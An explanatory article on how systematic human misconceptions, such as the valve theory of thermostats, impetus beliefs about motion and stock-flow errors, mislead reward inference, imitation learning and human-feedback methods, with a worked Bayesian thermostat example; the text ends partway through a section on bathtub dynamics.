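# How systematic human misconceptions about the world corrupt learning from demonstrations

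## Learning from people who may be wrong about how the world works

Machine-learning systems often learn their goals or skills from people. Driving well is easier than writing down what good driving is, so an engineer can record a good driver and train an algorithm on the recording. Chatbot developers show people pairs of answers and train the system on their choices. In both cases, people's behaviour substitutes for a standard that nobody has written down, and the algorithm needs a model of how that behaviour came about.

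Most of these theories assume that the person understands the situation, which is often false. Cognitive scientists have documented false beliefs about physical and causal systems that are stable, shared by many people and wrong in a predictable direction. Such a belief is a *misconception*. Someone who acts on a misconception may work against their own aim. An algorithm that assumes the person is well informed then has to attribute the action to an unusual preference, carelessness or a skill worth copying.

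### Dynamics, reward and value

Researchers usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the standard definition. In a heated house, for example, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the room temperature, the position of the dial, and whether the furnace is burning. The *actions* are what the person can do, which here means turning the dial to some number. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. A *reward function* represents what the person wants as a numerical score, so an hour at a comfortable temperature might score 1 and an hour in the cold 0. A *policy* describes what the person does, but not why, by giving the probability of each action in each state.

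*Value* is the total future reward that a person can expect from a state, usually with later rewards counting for less. It can differ sharply from the current reward. For example, a cold room with the furnace running has low reward now but high value, because the room will soon be warm. A sensible person acts on value, which depends on a prediction of what will happen next.

The person makes this prediction using a *mental model*, an internal picture of how the system behaves. The *believed dynamics* are the probabilities the person assumes when choosing or judging an action, and they may differ from the *true dynamics*, the probabilities that actually govern the house.

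### Three ways of learning from a person

*Reward inference* means working out a reward function from behaviour. When the behaviour consists of demonstrations, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function is useful because it carries over to new circumstances. A system that has inferred its owner's preference for 20 degrees can aim for that temperature with a heat pump it has never controlled, whereas a record of dial movements on the old furnace would be of little help. Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. Some researchers use it only as a step towards good imitation, so it need not match what the demonstrator wanted. Others want to learn the preferences themselves, so a wrong reward function is a failure even if it reproduces every observed action.

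*Imitation learning* trains a policy, without inferring a reward, to do what the demonstrator did in similar states. An imitating controller sets the dial to 28 on cold evenings because the owner used to, regardless of whether the owner wanted the room at 28 degrees.

With *human feedback*, people judge a system's behaviour through comparisons, ratings, corrections or interventions. This feedback, too, depends on what people predict the behaviour will do as well as on what they want. A homeowner who misunderstands the furnace may give a low rating to a controller that is heating the house correctly, because the dial setting looks too low.

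### The choice rule and the assumption inside it

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so a learner needs a model of the person that tolerates mistakes. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often and worse ones less often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best one. If one of two actions is better by $d$, the person picks it $e^{\beta d}$ times as often as the other, so for a given $\beta$ the choice depends only on the difference in their values.

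The person, though, is the one who works out $Q$, at least implicitly, and can only do so from the believed dynamics. With a hat to mark belief,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \hat V(s')\big]$$

where $\hat T$ gives the believed probability of each next state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\hat V$ is the value that the person expects from the next state onwards. A false belief gets in twice. It distorts the forecast of the next state, and it distorts $\hat V$, which sums up forecasts about everything after that.

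Skalse and Abate list the three models of behaviour that most inverse reinforcement learning relies on: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and maximal causal entropy, a related rule under which the person trades reward against keeping choices varied. All three take expectations over a single transition function, $T$, which describes the environment. They therefore make the *matched-dynamics assumption*, $\hat T = T$, where $\hat T$ represents the person's beliefs about what actions do. Because the standard notation has no separate symbol for these beliefs, a researcher can easily assume they are correct without noticing.

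*Misspecification* is any difference between the learner's model of the person and how the person really behaves. Skalse and Abate regard some of it as unavoidable outside narrow domains, and ask how much of it inference can tolerate. *Identifiability* is the separate question of whether even unlimited data would be enough to determine which explanation is right. Even with a correct model of the person, several reward functions can produce the same noisy-rational policy, and no number of observations can then distinguish them. Unknown beliefs make this harder, and theorists have proved that beliefs and wants cannot always be separated.

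### Mistakes that are not misconceptions

People go wrong in other ways, and each belongs in a different part of the equations.

Someone who means to set the dial to 20 may turn it slightly too far one evening and not far enough the next. $\beta$ accounts for these random slips, and they average out over enough evenings. But a misconception shifts the setting in the same direction every evening, so more data makes the learner more confident in a wrong inference.

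Missing information is also different from a misconception. A person who does not know that an upstairs window is open will misjudge how fast the house will warm up, but may understand heating perfectly well. The error is about the present state of the house, and telling the person about the window corrects it. Misconceptions can persist through a good deal of explanation, as the thermostat interviews below show.

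Other biases affect how people choose, and impatience is the clearest example. Suppose someone knows that the house will be warm in an hour and that an electric heater is expensive to run, but switches the heater on anyway and later regrets it. Their forecast was correct, but they depart from the standard model in how much weight they give the next ten minutes compared with the end-of-month bill.

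A learner that has only one explanation for people's mistakes will apply it to every mistake. If the learner assumes that people are noisily rational and that their beliefs about the dynamics are correct, it can explain mistakes only as random slips.

### Two theories of the thermostat

The best-known example of a misconception about an everyday machine comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, by the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986). Kempton chose thermostats partly because nobody studies them at school. People adjust them, typically more than once a day, using ideas picked up from experience or from each other. A machine can record this behaviour because it consists of turning one dial.

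Kempton had three sources of evidence. Exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households covered energy use in general, and eight more interviews, with 12 people, focused on comfort and the thermostat. Researchers at Princeton University had separately logged hourly thermostat settings over two years in 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey. Kempton had no interviews from those townhouses, so the link he draws between the thermostat settings and the residents' beliefs is a hypothesis.

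He drew two theories from the interviews. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting. The furnace runs at one constant rate, and the dial only controls when it stops. In the *valve theory*, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong for an ordinary furnace. A valve theorist who comes home to a cold house, unlike a feedback theorist, will turn the dial well past the temperature they want in order to reach it sooner.

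Kempton's clearest example was a well-educated man in his thirties whom he calls Bill. Bill compared the dial to a car's gas pedal, and named electric mixers and faucets as similar devices. He thought the person operating the thermostat kept the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. He called himself ignorant about thermostats, yet gave a complete account of how he thought they worked. When the questions led him to his parents' furnace, which had switched itself on and off at night, he invented a feedback device on the spot to explain it and treated it as a special case. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people, who all believed the feedback theory, said they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning the dial up to heat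 the house faster.

Bill believed that turning the thermostat higher would warm the house faster, but he did not always act on this belief. He considered turning it up high to get warm fast "sinful", and sometimes he set it to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold. On those evenings he behaved like someone with the correct theory, so a record of his thermostat settings would not have revealed his misconception.

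The New Jersey records contain patterns that fit each theory. In one house, the setting changed at around 8 in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when people's activities change. In another, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, between 61 and 85°F (16 and 29°C). Kempton attributed the second pattern to a valve theory but conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could also produce it.

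Of the 12 people in the focused interviews, two held the valve theory in full and at least three more held it in part. Kempton also drew on two outside surveys. In Wales, researchers asked residents of 38 new houses whether a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full, and 62% said it would. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would set the dial above the desired temperature for faster heating, depending on which analogies they had just been thinking about. Kempton estimated from this evidence that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, and he suspected that most people held some mixture of the two theories. The samples are small and the estimated range is wide. The variation among the students also suggests that for some people the belief depends on which comparison comes to mind first.

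Kempton then argued that the valve theory can work well in practice. It implies that colder weather calls for a higher setting, which is good advice in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also implies that a higher setting will make a chilled person comfortable sooner. This is often true, but for a reason that isn't part of the theory. Clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than air, so a person can still feel cold when the air has reached the right temperature. The theory also correctly implies that lower settings burn less fuel. One woman's husband held the more accurate feedback theory, but wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. Kempton also noted that the valve theory leads people to waste effort on constant adjustment, and to waste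 fuel when they forget to turn the dial back down.

False beliefs that don't cause obvious failures are a problem for a machine that learns from people, because the results don't expose the error to either the person or the algorithm. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat controls the flow of heat like a valve turns the dial up, the house gets warm, and nothing in the experience contradicts the belief.

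### Later tests

Kempton later collected both interviews and dial records from the same homes, and *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss* describes cases from seven Michigan houses fitted with instruments over two years. One couple explained their thermostat almost as an engineer would, and their settings followed a regular daily cycle. In a household of three generations, the setting varied between 50 and 86°F (10 and 30°C), which Kempton thought unlikely to reflect changes in what the family wanted. In the first interview, the woman who ran the household described the furnace switching itself on and off, and he took her for a feedback theorist. She explained in a second interview, when they discussed graphs of her dial settings, that she turned the dial to 85°F to get the house hot and then turned it back down. She described both mechanisms without any sign of conflict,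 which supports his suspicion that people hold mixtures of theories.

The same research found that everyone who gave clear answers thought a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of heated space, when the loss depends on the exterior surface. This misconception made no measurable difference, because the rooms people closed off all had outside walls, and closing those does save heat. An observer could not have detected it from dial records, since a false belief shows in behaviour only where it leads people to act differently than they would if they knew the truth.

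In a larger survey a generation later, Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015), in *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, put true-or-false questions to 192 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A little over a third agreed that a higher setting heats the house faster, which is within Kempton's range. About as many made the opposite mistake, as the woman's husband had, and thought that turning the heat down at night or in an empty house uses more energy than leaving it alone. The respondents were not a representative sample, and agreeing with a sentence is weaker evidence than turning a dial. Still, the agreement with estimates from the 1980s suggests that the valve theory is not just a product of that decade's equipment.

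Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial*, tried to work from behaviour alone, using about a year of settings from smart radiator controls in 47 flats. In around half of the flats, residents changed the setting occasionally, in step with the weather, as the feedback theory predicts. In about a quarter, they hardly touched the controls. In the remaining quarter, they switched between the lowest and highest settings almost daily, as valve theorists might, but Aragon and colleagues judged that they were probably continuing an old habit, because the building's previous radiator valves had only two useful positions, fully open and fully closed. They had no systematic interviews to confirm this. The candidate explanations also include a "timer" model and an "on/off switch" model, which other researchers have proposed since Kempton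 and which Revell and Stanton (2013) mention in *Using the notion of mental models in design to encourage optimal behaviour*.

### Thermostats that learn from the dial

The Nest thermostat, a commercial product, also infers what people want from their dial settings and uses them to build a heating schedule. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (Nest Labs, 2014) explains that the algorithm treats every interaction as a preference for a particular temperature at a particular time. If the user leaves the dial alone, the algorithm counts that as satisfaction. Nest Labs checked the design by simulating energy savings and by running a six-week trial that compared how often users adjusted the temperature and whether they liked the result. Neither test would show whether a user who turned the dial to 80°F wanted the room at 80°F.

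According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, a help page for older models, after about a week the device learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. This rule helps filter out random slips, which seldom repeat. It does not filter out errors caused by the valve theory, because someone who comes home cold at six each evening and turns the dial to 80 to heat the house faster will produce the required pattern in two days.

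Users have noticed the gap between a thermostat's setting and their intention even when no misconception causes it. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest. One had turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and complained that the device treated this as a daily preference. The device had only the temperature setting to learn from, with no information about the visit.

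### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, a person comes home to a cold room and wants it at 20 degrees. The dial has two settings, 20 and 28. The person loses 1 point for every ten minutes in the cold and 2 points for having to return to the dial later. The furnace takes an hour to reach 20 degrees at either setting, but setting 28 also requires turning the dial down afterward, so setting 20 is worth −6 and setting 28 is worth −8. A valve theorist, who believes a higher setting heats the room faster, expects setting 28 to reach 20 degrees in twenty minutes and therefore values it at −4, while still valuing setting 20 at −6. The reward function is the same in both calculations, but the false belief about the dynamics leads the person to choose 28 instead of 20.

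In both calculations, the setting that looks better scores 2 points higher than the other. With $\beta = 1.5$, the choice rule makes it $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely to be chosen, so the person picks it about 20 times in 21. We assume that someone who really wants 28 degrees sets 28 just as reliably.

A learner now watches the person set the dial to 28. Few people want a room at 28 degrees, so the learner starts with odds of 9:1 in favour of "wants 20". Under the matched-dynamics assumption, a person who wants 28 chooses this setting 20 times in 21, and a person who wants 20 chooses it only by a slip, 1 time in 21. The observation therefore multiplies the odds for "wants 28" by 20, from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If the person does the same on two more evenings, the odds rise by a factor of 20 each time, to 8,000:9, or 99.9%.

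A second learner assigns a 30% probability to the person holding the valve theory, whatever temperature they want. It starts with three explanations: the person wants 20 and understands the thermostat (63%), wants 20 and holds the valve theory (27%), or wants 28 (10%). Setting 28 is strong evidence against the first explanation and fits the other two equally well. As the probability of the first explanation falls toward zero, the other two stay in the ratio 27 to 10, so the probability that the person wants 20 settles at 73%.

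| What the learner has seen | "Wants 20" if it assumes correct beliefs | "Wants 20" if it allows the valve theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 90% |
| Dial set to 28 once | 31% | 75% |
| Dial set to 28 twice | 2.2% | 73% |
| Dial set to 28 three times | 0.1% | 73% |
| After that, dial turned down once when the room reaches 20 | 2.2% | 98% |

Seeing the same choice on a hundred more evenings would not change the 73%, because both remaining explanations predict that choice with the same probability. The figure depends on the learner's starting assumptions, mainly about how common the valve theory is. At the two ends of Kempton's estimate, 25% and 50%, the probability would settle at 69% and 82%. At 5%, it would fall to 31%, and the learner would favour the wrong answer.

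The two explanations predict different actions when the room reaches 20 degrees. A valve theorist who wants 20 turns the dial down, and someone who wants 28 leaves it alone. If people are as reliable here as before, seeing the dial turned down once raises the second learner's probability that the person wants 20 from 73% to 98%. After its three evenings of observations, the first learner barely changes its estimate and still gives "wants 28" a probability of nearly 98%.

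Suppose instead that the first learner had seen the whole routine every evening, with the person turning the dial up to 28 and then back down once the room reached 20. The two observations would cancel, and the learner would stay at its original 90% for "wants 20". It would still favor the correct temperature, but its assumptions would force it to treat one of the two actions each evening as a mistake, when both were part of the person's plan. If it also had to estimate $\beta$ from these observations, it would conclude that the person was choosing at random, even though they followed the same plan every night.

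## False beliefs about how objects move

Few people have studied thermostats, but everyone has watched things fall, roll and swing, and many people have also been taught why they do. Yet since the 1970s, psychologists who study *intuitive physics*, the everyday understanding of how objects behave, have found that people often get motion badly wrong on paper, even though the same people can catch a ball. This suggests that experience and teaching don't reliably correct mental models.

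### Curved tubes, cut strings and dropped objects

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), at Johns Hopkins University, showed 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked where each ball would go once nothing was bending its path. The correct answer is a straight line. According to *Naive physics*, a news report in The Christian Science Monitor that year, 32 of the students had taken at least one physics course. Yet a third of the students drew the ball continuing to curve after it left a C-shaped tube, and half did so when the tube was a spiral. In interviews, some said that the tube gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually run out.

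Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) asked college students to draw the path a ball swinging on a string would take if someone cut the string at various points in the swing. At the bottom of the swing the ball is moving sideways, so it falls forward in a parabola. At the end of the swing it is momentarily still, so it drops straight down. Three quarters of the students got the problem wrong. About a third thought a ball released at the end of its swing would fly off in a parabola.

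A third kind of error concerns carried objects. A ball dropped from a moving aeroplane keeps the plane's forward speed and, if air resistance is small, lands far ahead of where it was released. In McCloskey's version of this problem, 36% of people said that it would fall straight down (cited in Cooke and Breedin, 1994, *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*). McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) named this the *straight-down belief* and traced it to a visual illusion. People tend to see a falling object's motion relative to whatever was carrying it, and if the carrier keeps moving steadily, the object does fall straight down relative to it.

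| Situation | Common wrong answer | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ball leaves a C-shaped tube | It keeps curving | 33% |
| Ball leaves a spiral tube | It keeps curving | 51% |
| Ball on a whirled string comes free | It keeps curving | 30% |
| String of a pendulum is cut | Various | 75% |
| Ball falls from a moving aeroplane | It drops straight down | 36% |

The pendulum figure is larger partly because it includes every kind of mistake, while the other figures each include only one. A mistake counts as a systematic misconception only if it is wrong in a predictable direction. If people each draw a different wrong path, a learner cannot correct for their errors with a single adjustment.

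### A medieval theory of motion

McCloskey argued that most of these mistakes come from one theory people hold, that setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or *impetus*, which keeps it going and then fades. Medieval scholars held much the same view. According to this theory, a ball leaving a spiral tube has acquired a curved impetus, a ball cut from a pendulum follows its arc until the impetus runs out, and a carried ball never had any impetus of its own. McCloskey interviewed 13 people at length about their answers and judged that 11 of them held the theory.

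If McCloskey is right, the problem for a machine that learns from people is fairly tractable, because an engineer can write the theory down as one set of believed dynamics. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, did so for the pendulum. Suppose that the string has length $L$ and makes an angle $\theta_c$ with the vertical at the moment of the cut, with the ball swinging to the right. On the impetus theory, the ball carries on along its arc through some further angle $\theta_o$ and then drops, so it lands at

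$$x = L\sin(\theta_c + \theta_o)$$

In Newtonian physics the ball keeps its horizontal velocity $v_x$ while gravity, $g$, accelerates it downwards:

$$x = x_0 + v_x t, \qquad y = y_0 + v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

Suppose a ball on a 1.5-metre string swings out to 35 degrees, so it passes the bottom at about 2.3 metres per second. If the string breaks there and the ball falls one metre, it lands just over a metre further along. Someone who believes in impetus, with a $\theta_o$ of, say, 10 degrees, expects it to land 26 centimetres along, and someone with the straight-down belief expects it to land directly below. If a person puts a bucket at the 26-centimetre mark, a learner that assumes correct physics must conclude that the person wanted the ball to miss or placed the bucket carelessly. A learner that uses the impetus equation can infer that the person was trying to catch the ball, and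 it needs to estimate only one unknown number, $\theta_o$.

### Pieces that the question brings to mind

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, doubts that people hold any such theory. diSessa (2002) describes untaught knowledge of physics as a great many small intuitions, called *p-prims* (short for phenomenological primitives), each triggered by particular circumstances. Examples are that more effort gives more result, that motion dies away, and that one influence can overcome another. diSessa's history of the field gives the example of a ball tossed into the air. Once the ball has left the hand, the only force needed to explain its motion is gravity, which slows it to a stop and then speeds it up on the way down. Many students instead describe an upward force that fades, balances gravity at the top and then becomes weaker than gravity. That sounds like impetus theory, but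 a student could equally have assembled it on the spot from the intuitions about dying away and overcoming.

The two accounts make different predictions about consistency. A person with a theory should apply it wherever it fits, however the problem is drawn. Cooke and Breedin tested this on 60 people, half of whom had taken a college physics course with a laboratory. Each person answered 12 problems, which showed a tube, a cliff, a pendulum and a rocket in three drawings each. Some people drew the object's path, others chose it from four options, and everyone wrote down a reason.

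Only three people gave impetus explanations for all three drawings of a problem in at least two of the four situations, and even they gave other kinds of explanation elsewhere. By the same test, 11 people consistently gave Newtonian explanations. The ball rolling off the cliff and the rocket firing its engine sideways are the same physics problem, since both combine a steady velocity with an acceleration at right angles to it. Yet people got the cliff right 72% of the time and the rocket only 31%. Impetus explanations also didn't reliably go with wrong predictions, since about half of the 83 accompanied a correct path.

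Nearly half of the 720 written explanations left out something essential or merely restated the problem. Long interviews like McCloskey's might have drawn a theory out of some of those people. But an interviewer who keeps asking why can also help create the theory. In Kempton's study, for example, a thermostat owner invented a feedback device mid-conversation. Cooke and Breedin make a similar point about leading questions.

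Untrained people also did better when they chose a path than when they drew one. On the pendulum problem, they drew the correct path in 11 of 45 attempts but picked it out in 30 of 45. If everyone who could not have drawn it had guessed, the score would have risen to only about 20. A second experiment, with 148 people and two options per problem, is less convincing. Untrained people drew the right path 58% of the time and chose it 75% of the time, a gap that guessing alone could produce. But guessing would also be hard for McCloskey to explain, because the wrong option always showed a standard misconception, and anyone who firmly held that misconception should have chosen that option.

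Other work has cast doubt on the single theory without quite replacing it. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of the people they tested thought a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand, whereas a fading impetus should make it slow down. In *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) examined an earlier claim that children's ideas of force are coherent, and objected that neither "coherent" nor "fragmented" is clearly defined. Their own students fell in between, with ideas that were neither chaotic nor strongly systematic.

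Students' ideas about force seem to vary with culture or schooling. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (Clark, 2014) reports that earlier studies in an international series had found differences between every city and country they compared, both in how consistent students were and in what they took force to mean. Clark compared two Turkish cities and found no difference between them, though students' grade level and academic major did matter. An engineer who measured how students in one country believe objects move would have little reason to expect the same measurements in another.

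For a learner, fragments are harder to handle than a theory. If $c$ stands for the context, meaning the wording, the picture and the kind of answer required, then the choice rule has to become

$$P(a \mid s, c) \propto e^{\beta \hat Q_c(s,a)}$$

with separate believed dynamics behind each $\hat Q_c$. Evidence about the cliff no longer says much about the rocket. The learner needs data from every context in which it means to interpret people, or else a theory of which contexts call up which intuitions, and nobody has a complete one. Methods that infer a player's beliefs from the simulated spacecraft game Lunar Lander, for instance, have the advantage of watching people in a single context.

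The fragments account may also fit people's beliefs about thermostats. Kempton reported that students gave different answers depending on which analogy they had just been thinking about, and the valve theory looks much like the intuition that more effort gives more result.

### Correct physics with uncertain inputs

A newer group of researchers thinks people understand physics roughly correctly but work from poor information. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) applied this idea to collisions. People who watch two objects collide show well-known biases in judging which is heavier, which earlier psychologists had attributed to crude rules of thumb. Sanborn and colleagues reproduced many of these errors with a model that applies Newton's laws to imprecise estimates of the objects' speeds.

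Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", and tested the idea on towers of blocks that might topple. Their model estimates where the blocks are, adds some random error, simulates what happens next several times and counts how often the tower falls. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to how a computer game generates somewhat realistic video. People's judgments closely matched the model's, including on towers that look unstable but are not.

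Uncertainty of this kind can bias people's answers in one direction as well as make them less precise. The distance a ball travels horizontally while falling depends on the square root of gravity, so equal overestimates and underestimates of gravity do not cancel out. Someone who understands the laws of motion but thinks gravity is equally likely to be 25% stronger or 25% weaker than it really is will, on average, expect the ball to land about 2% too far away.

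Smith and colleagues looked for such biases with a simulated pendulum on a computer screen. In one task, students moved a bucket to catch a ball after a knife cut its string. In the other, the bucket stayed still and the students chose when to cut the string. The screen hid the falling ball, so students couldn't use its path to guide their responses. The researchers kept data from 32 students, who did each task 240 times.

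The students were good at both tasks, and the errors they made were similar. When catching, they tended to put the bucket too close to the middle of the screen. When releasing, they usually overshot. A single model explained these errors better than two opposing false beliefs could. It combined Newton's laws with uncertainty about how far behind the screen the pendulum hung and some noise in prediction and timing. The model's errors correlated with the students' errors at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing.

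Smith and colleagues also fitted the impetus equation, the straight-down belief and two rules in which the ball flies off in a straight line. All four fitted much worse than Newtonian physics. On a standard score that penalises models for extra parameters, impetus was worse by 3,345 and the straight-down belief by 14,698. A gap of 10 normally counts as strong evidence. These gaps are totals for all 32 students, and individuals varied. Newtonian physics fitted 24 of them best, and impetus fitted five best.

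There are good reasons to doubt that people predict motion only by simulating it. Marcus and Davis (2013) objected that people seem accurate about some physical principles and wrong about others, so success with block towers may not carry over. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) presents a more damaging problem. People watched short videos of physical scenes and rated how likely various outcomes were. They rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events on its own, which is impossible. Someone who mentally simulated the scene a hundred times and counted the outcomes could not make this mistake, because every run that contains both events also contains the one. So at least some judgments about moving objects do not come from counting simulated outcomes, even when people have watched a video rather than read a description.

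An algorithm that mistook uncertainty for misconception would also make the wrong correction. A demonstrator who misjudges distance needs a better camera angle, and the learner should model what that person can see. If the learner instead changed its model of the person's beliefs about physics, it would add a second error without fixing the first.

### People who can do it but cannot draw it

After the catching and releasing tasks, Smith and colleagues gave the same students four pendulums on paper and asked them to draw where each ball would go. Only seven of the 32 drew paths roughly consistent with Newtonian physics, and only 6% got all four right. Of the 24 students whose catching and releasing best fitted a Newtonian model, 12 drew the ball flying off in a straight line at an angle. None of the other eight, whom a non-Newtonian model fitted better, drew the kind of path their model predicted.

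The drawings also varied more from student to student than the catches did. A student's errors correlated with everyone else's at 0.76 on average for catching, but only 0.29 for drawing. No single drawing pattern accounted for more than 22% of the students. By the definition used here, many of these drawings are mistakes rather than misconceptions, because they are neither widely shared nor wrong in a common direction. Adding noise does not reconcile the drawings with the simulation account either, because their errors ran, if anything, opposite to those the noisy Newtonian model predicts.

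The paper showed only a still pendulum, so seeing it move might have made the difference. To test this, Smith and colleagues had another 67 students draw on a screen, half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching did not help overall, and it made answers worse for a ball released at the very end of its swing. In that case, 6% of those who had seen the motion answered correctly, against 24% of those who had not, apparently because watching the swing led people to think the ball was still moving.

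This is good evidence that people use different knowledge for different tasks, although the comparison is not perfectly even, because the drawing always came last and each student made four drawings but hundreds of catches. Smith and colleagues suggest that students may have thought "draw the path" meant showing the general direction, whereas a bucket slightly out of place misses the ball. They did not test whether asking for precision would improve the drawings.

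Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening (1993) had found a similar split with a real ball. Children and adults pushed it off a raised platform to hit a target on the floor. A higher platform gives the ball longer to fall, so it needs a gentler push, and people generally did push more gently from higher platforms. But when they rated the necessary speed on a scale, many got the effect of height wrong. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports the same result for McCloskey's tube. People were more accurate when they had to catch an actual ball coming out of it than when they answered the usual question.

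But acting on an object does not always lead people to use more accurate physics. McCloskey and Kohl (1983) asked people to push a puck through a curved section, and a quarter of them moved it in a way that suggested they expected it to keep curving. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) found that children showed the straight-down belief even when predicting the path of a real ball falling from a moving toy train. Familiarity might explain some of the difference, since most people have caught many balls but have hardly ever launched a puck around a bend. Consistent with this, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) found that people make fewer errors about a curved tube when it is a garden hose with water running through it.

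Systems that combine several kinds of human data can therefore receive sound demonstrations and wrong ratings from a person who wants the same thing both times. Suppose a person is teaching a robot arm to toss parts into a bin. Steering the arm by hand, the person releases each part at about the right moment. Later the developer shows the same person two still pictures, each with a dotted line for the planned path, and asks which plan is better. The person may well choose the one where the part drops straight into the bin from directly above, even though the moving arm would fling it past.

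A learner that assumes each person has one set of beliefs will make mistakes whichever source it relies on. If it treats the demonstrations as proof that the person understands motion, it will treat the rating as a real preference for steep paths. If it starts from the rating, it may "correct" demonstrations that were fine. It would do better to estimate the believed dynamics separately for each kind of feedback. Alternatively, a developer could let people catch, steer or intervene instead of asking them to judge a diagram, though the puck experiment suggests this may not always work.

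### What physics lessons leave behind

Some false beliefs about motion go away without teaching. *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects* (Krist, 2000) found that many children revise the belief that an object dropped from a moving carrier falls straight down between the ages of 8 and 12, with no formal instruction. Teaching also helps, but only partly. In studies that compare college-trained, school-trained and untrained groups, the trained groups make fewer errors, but of the same kinds, and seldom get above 80% correct. This persistence is one reason physicists built the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test with common misconceptions among its wrong answers.

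Cooke and Breedin's trained participants chose or drew the right path 75% of the time in the first experiment, against 51% for the untrained. On the rocket problem, the trained participants were right less than half the time. When they got a path right, they gave an incomplete or incorrect reason about half the time, though the scoring was strict and some of them probably knew more than they wrote. In the second experiment the trained group scored 95%, but it included physics graduate students and lecturers, everyone in it had passed a short physics test, and the scoring of the drawings was more lenient.

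A person may also answer correctly while suppressing a false belief. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements from ten fields, including mechanics, as true or false as fast as they could. Science and untaught intuition agree on some of the statements, such as that the Moon goes around the Earth, and conflict on others, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun. Students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten fields. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that people keep the early theory alongside the scientific one and have to suppress it each time.

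Reaction times cannot establish quite that much. A student might hesitate because people commonly say that the sun rises, without believing that it moves around the Earth. Still, the effect does not seem to be limited to students who half-remember their lessons. Young children often deny that plants are alive, and in a speeded task in Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

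Neither experiment involved rating a machine, so applying their results to human feedback is an extrapolation. But paid raters often work quickly, and developers often hire people with relevant degrees on the assumption that training has replaced their false beliefs. If training mostly teaches people to override those beliefs, a physicist hurrying through a queue of diagrams may answer the same question differently from one with time to think. $c$ should therefore include the pace of the work along with the wording and the picture.

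## False beliefs about accumulation, delay and growth

Debts, stockpiles and pollution build up over months or years, so people can repeat a mistake many times before they see its result. Researchers have found that even people with engineering degrees make large, predictable errors about such slow processes. These errors matter for reward inference because an observer would use decisions about savings, supplies and the climate to infer how much someone cares about the future.

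### The bathtub

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. Its *flows* are the rates at which it fills and drains. For a stock $S$ with inflow $I$ and outflow $O$,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I - O$$

The water in a bathtub rises as long as more comes in than goes out, even while someone is slowly closing the tap. Bank balances and national debts follow the same rule.

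In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) tested students at MIT's business school, more than half of whom had studied engineering, mathematics or science. The students saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a tub and drew the amount in it over time. In the easier version, 50 litres a second drained out while the inflow switched between 75 and 25 every four seconds, so the amount rose and fell by 100 litres in straight lines. The students met 77% of the scoring criteria on average, but a fifth of them did not show the water rising and falling at the right times. When the inflow sloped up and down instead of switching, the average score fell to 48%. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote the correct equations in the margin and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

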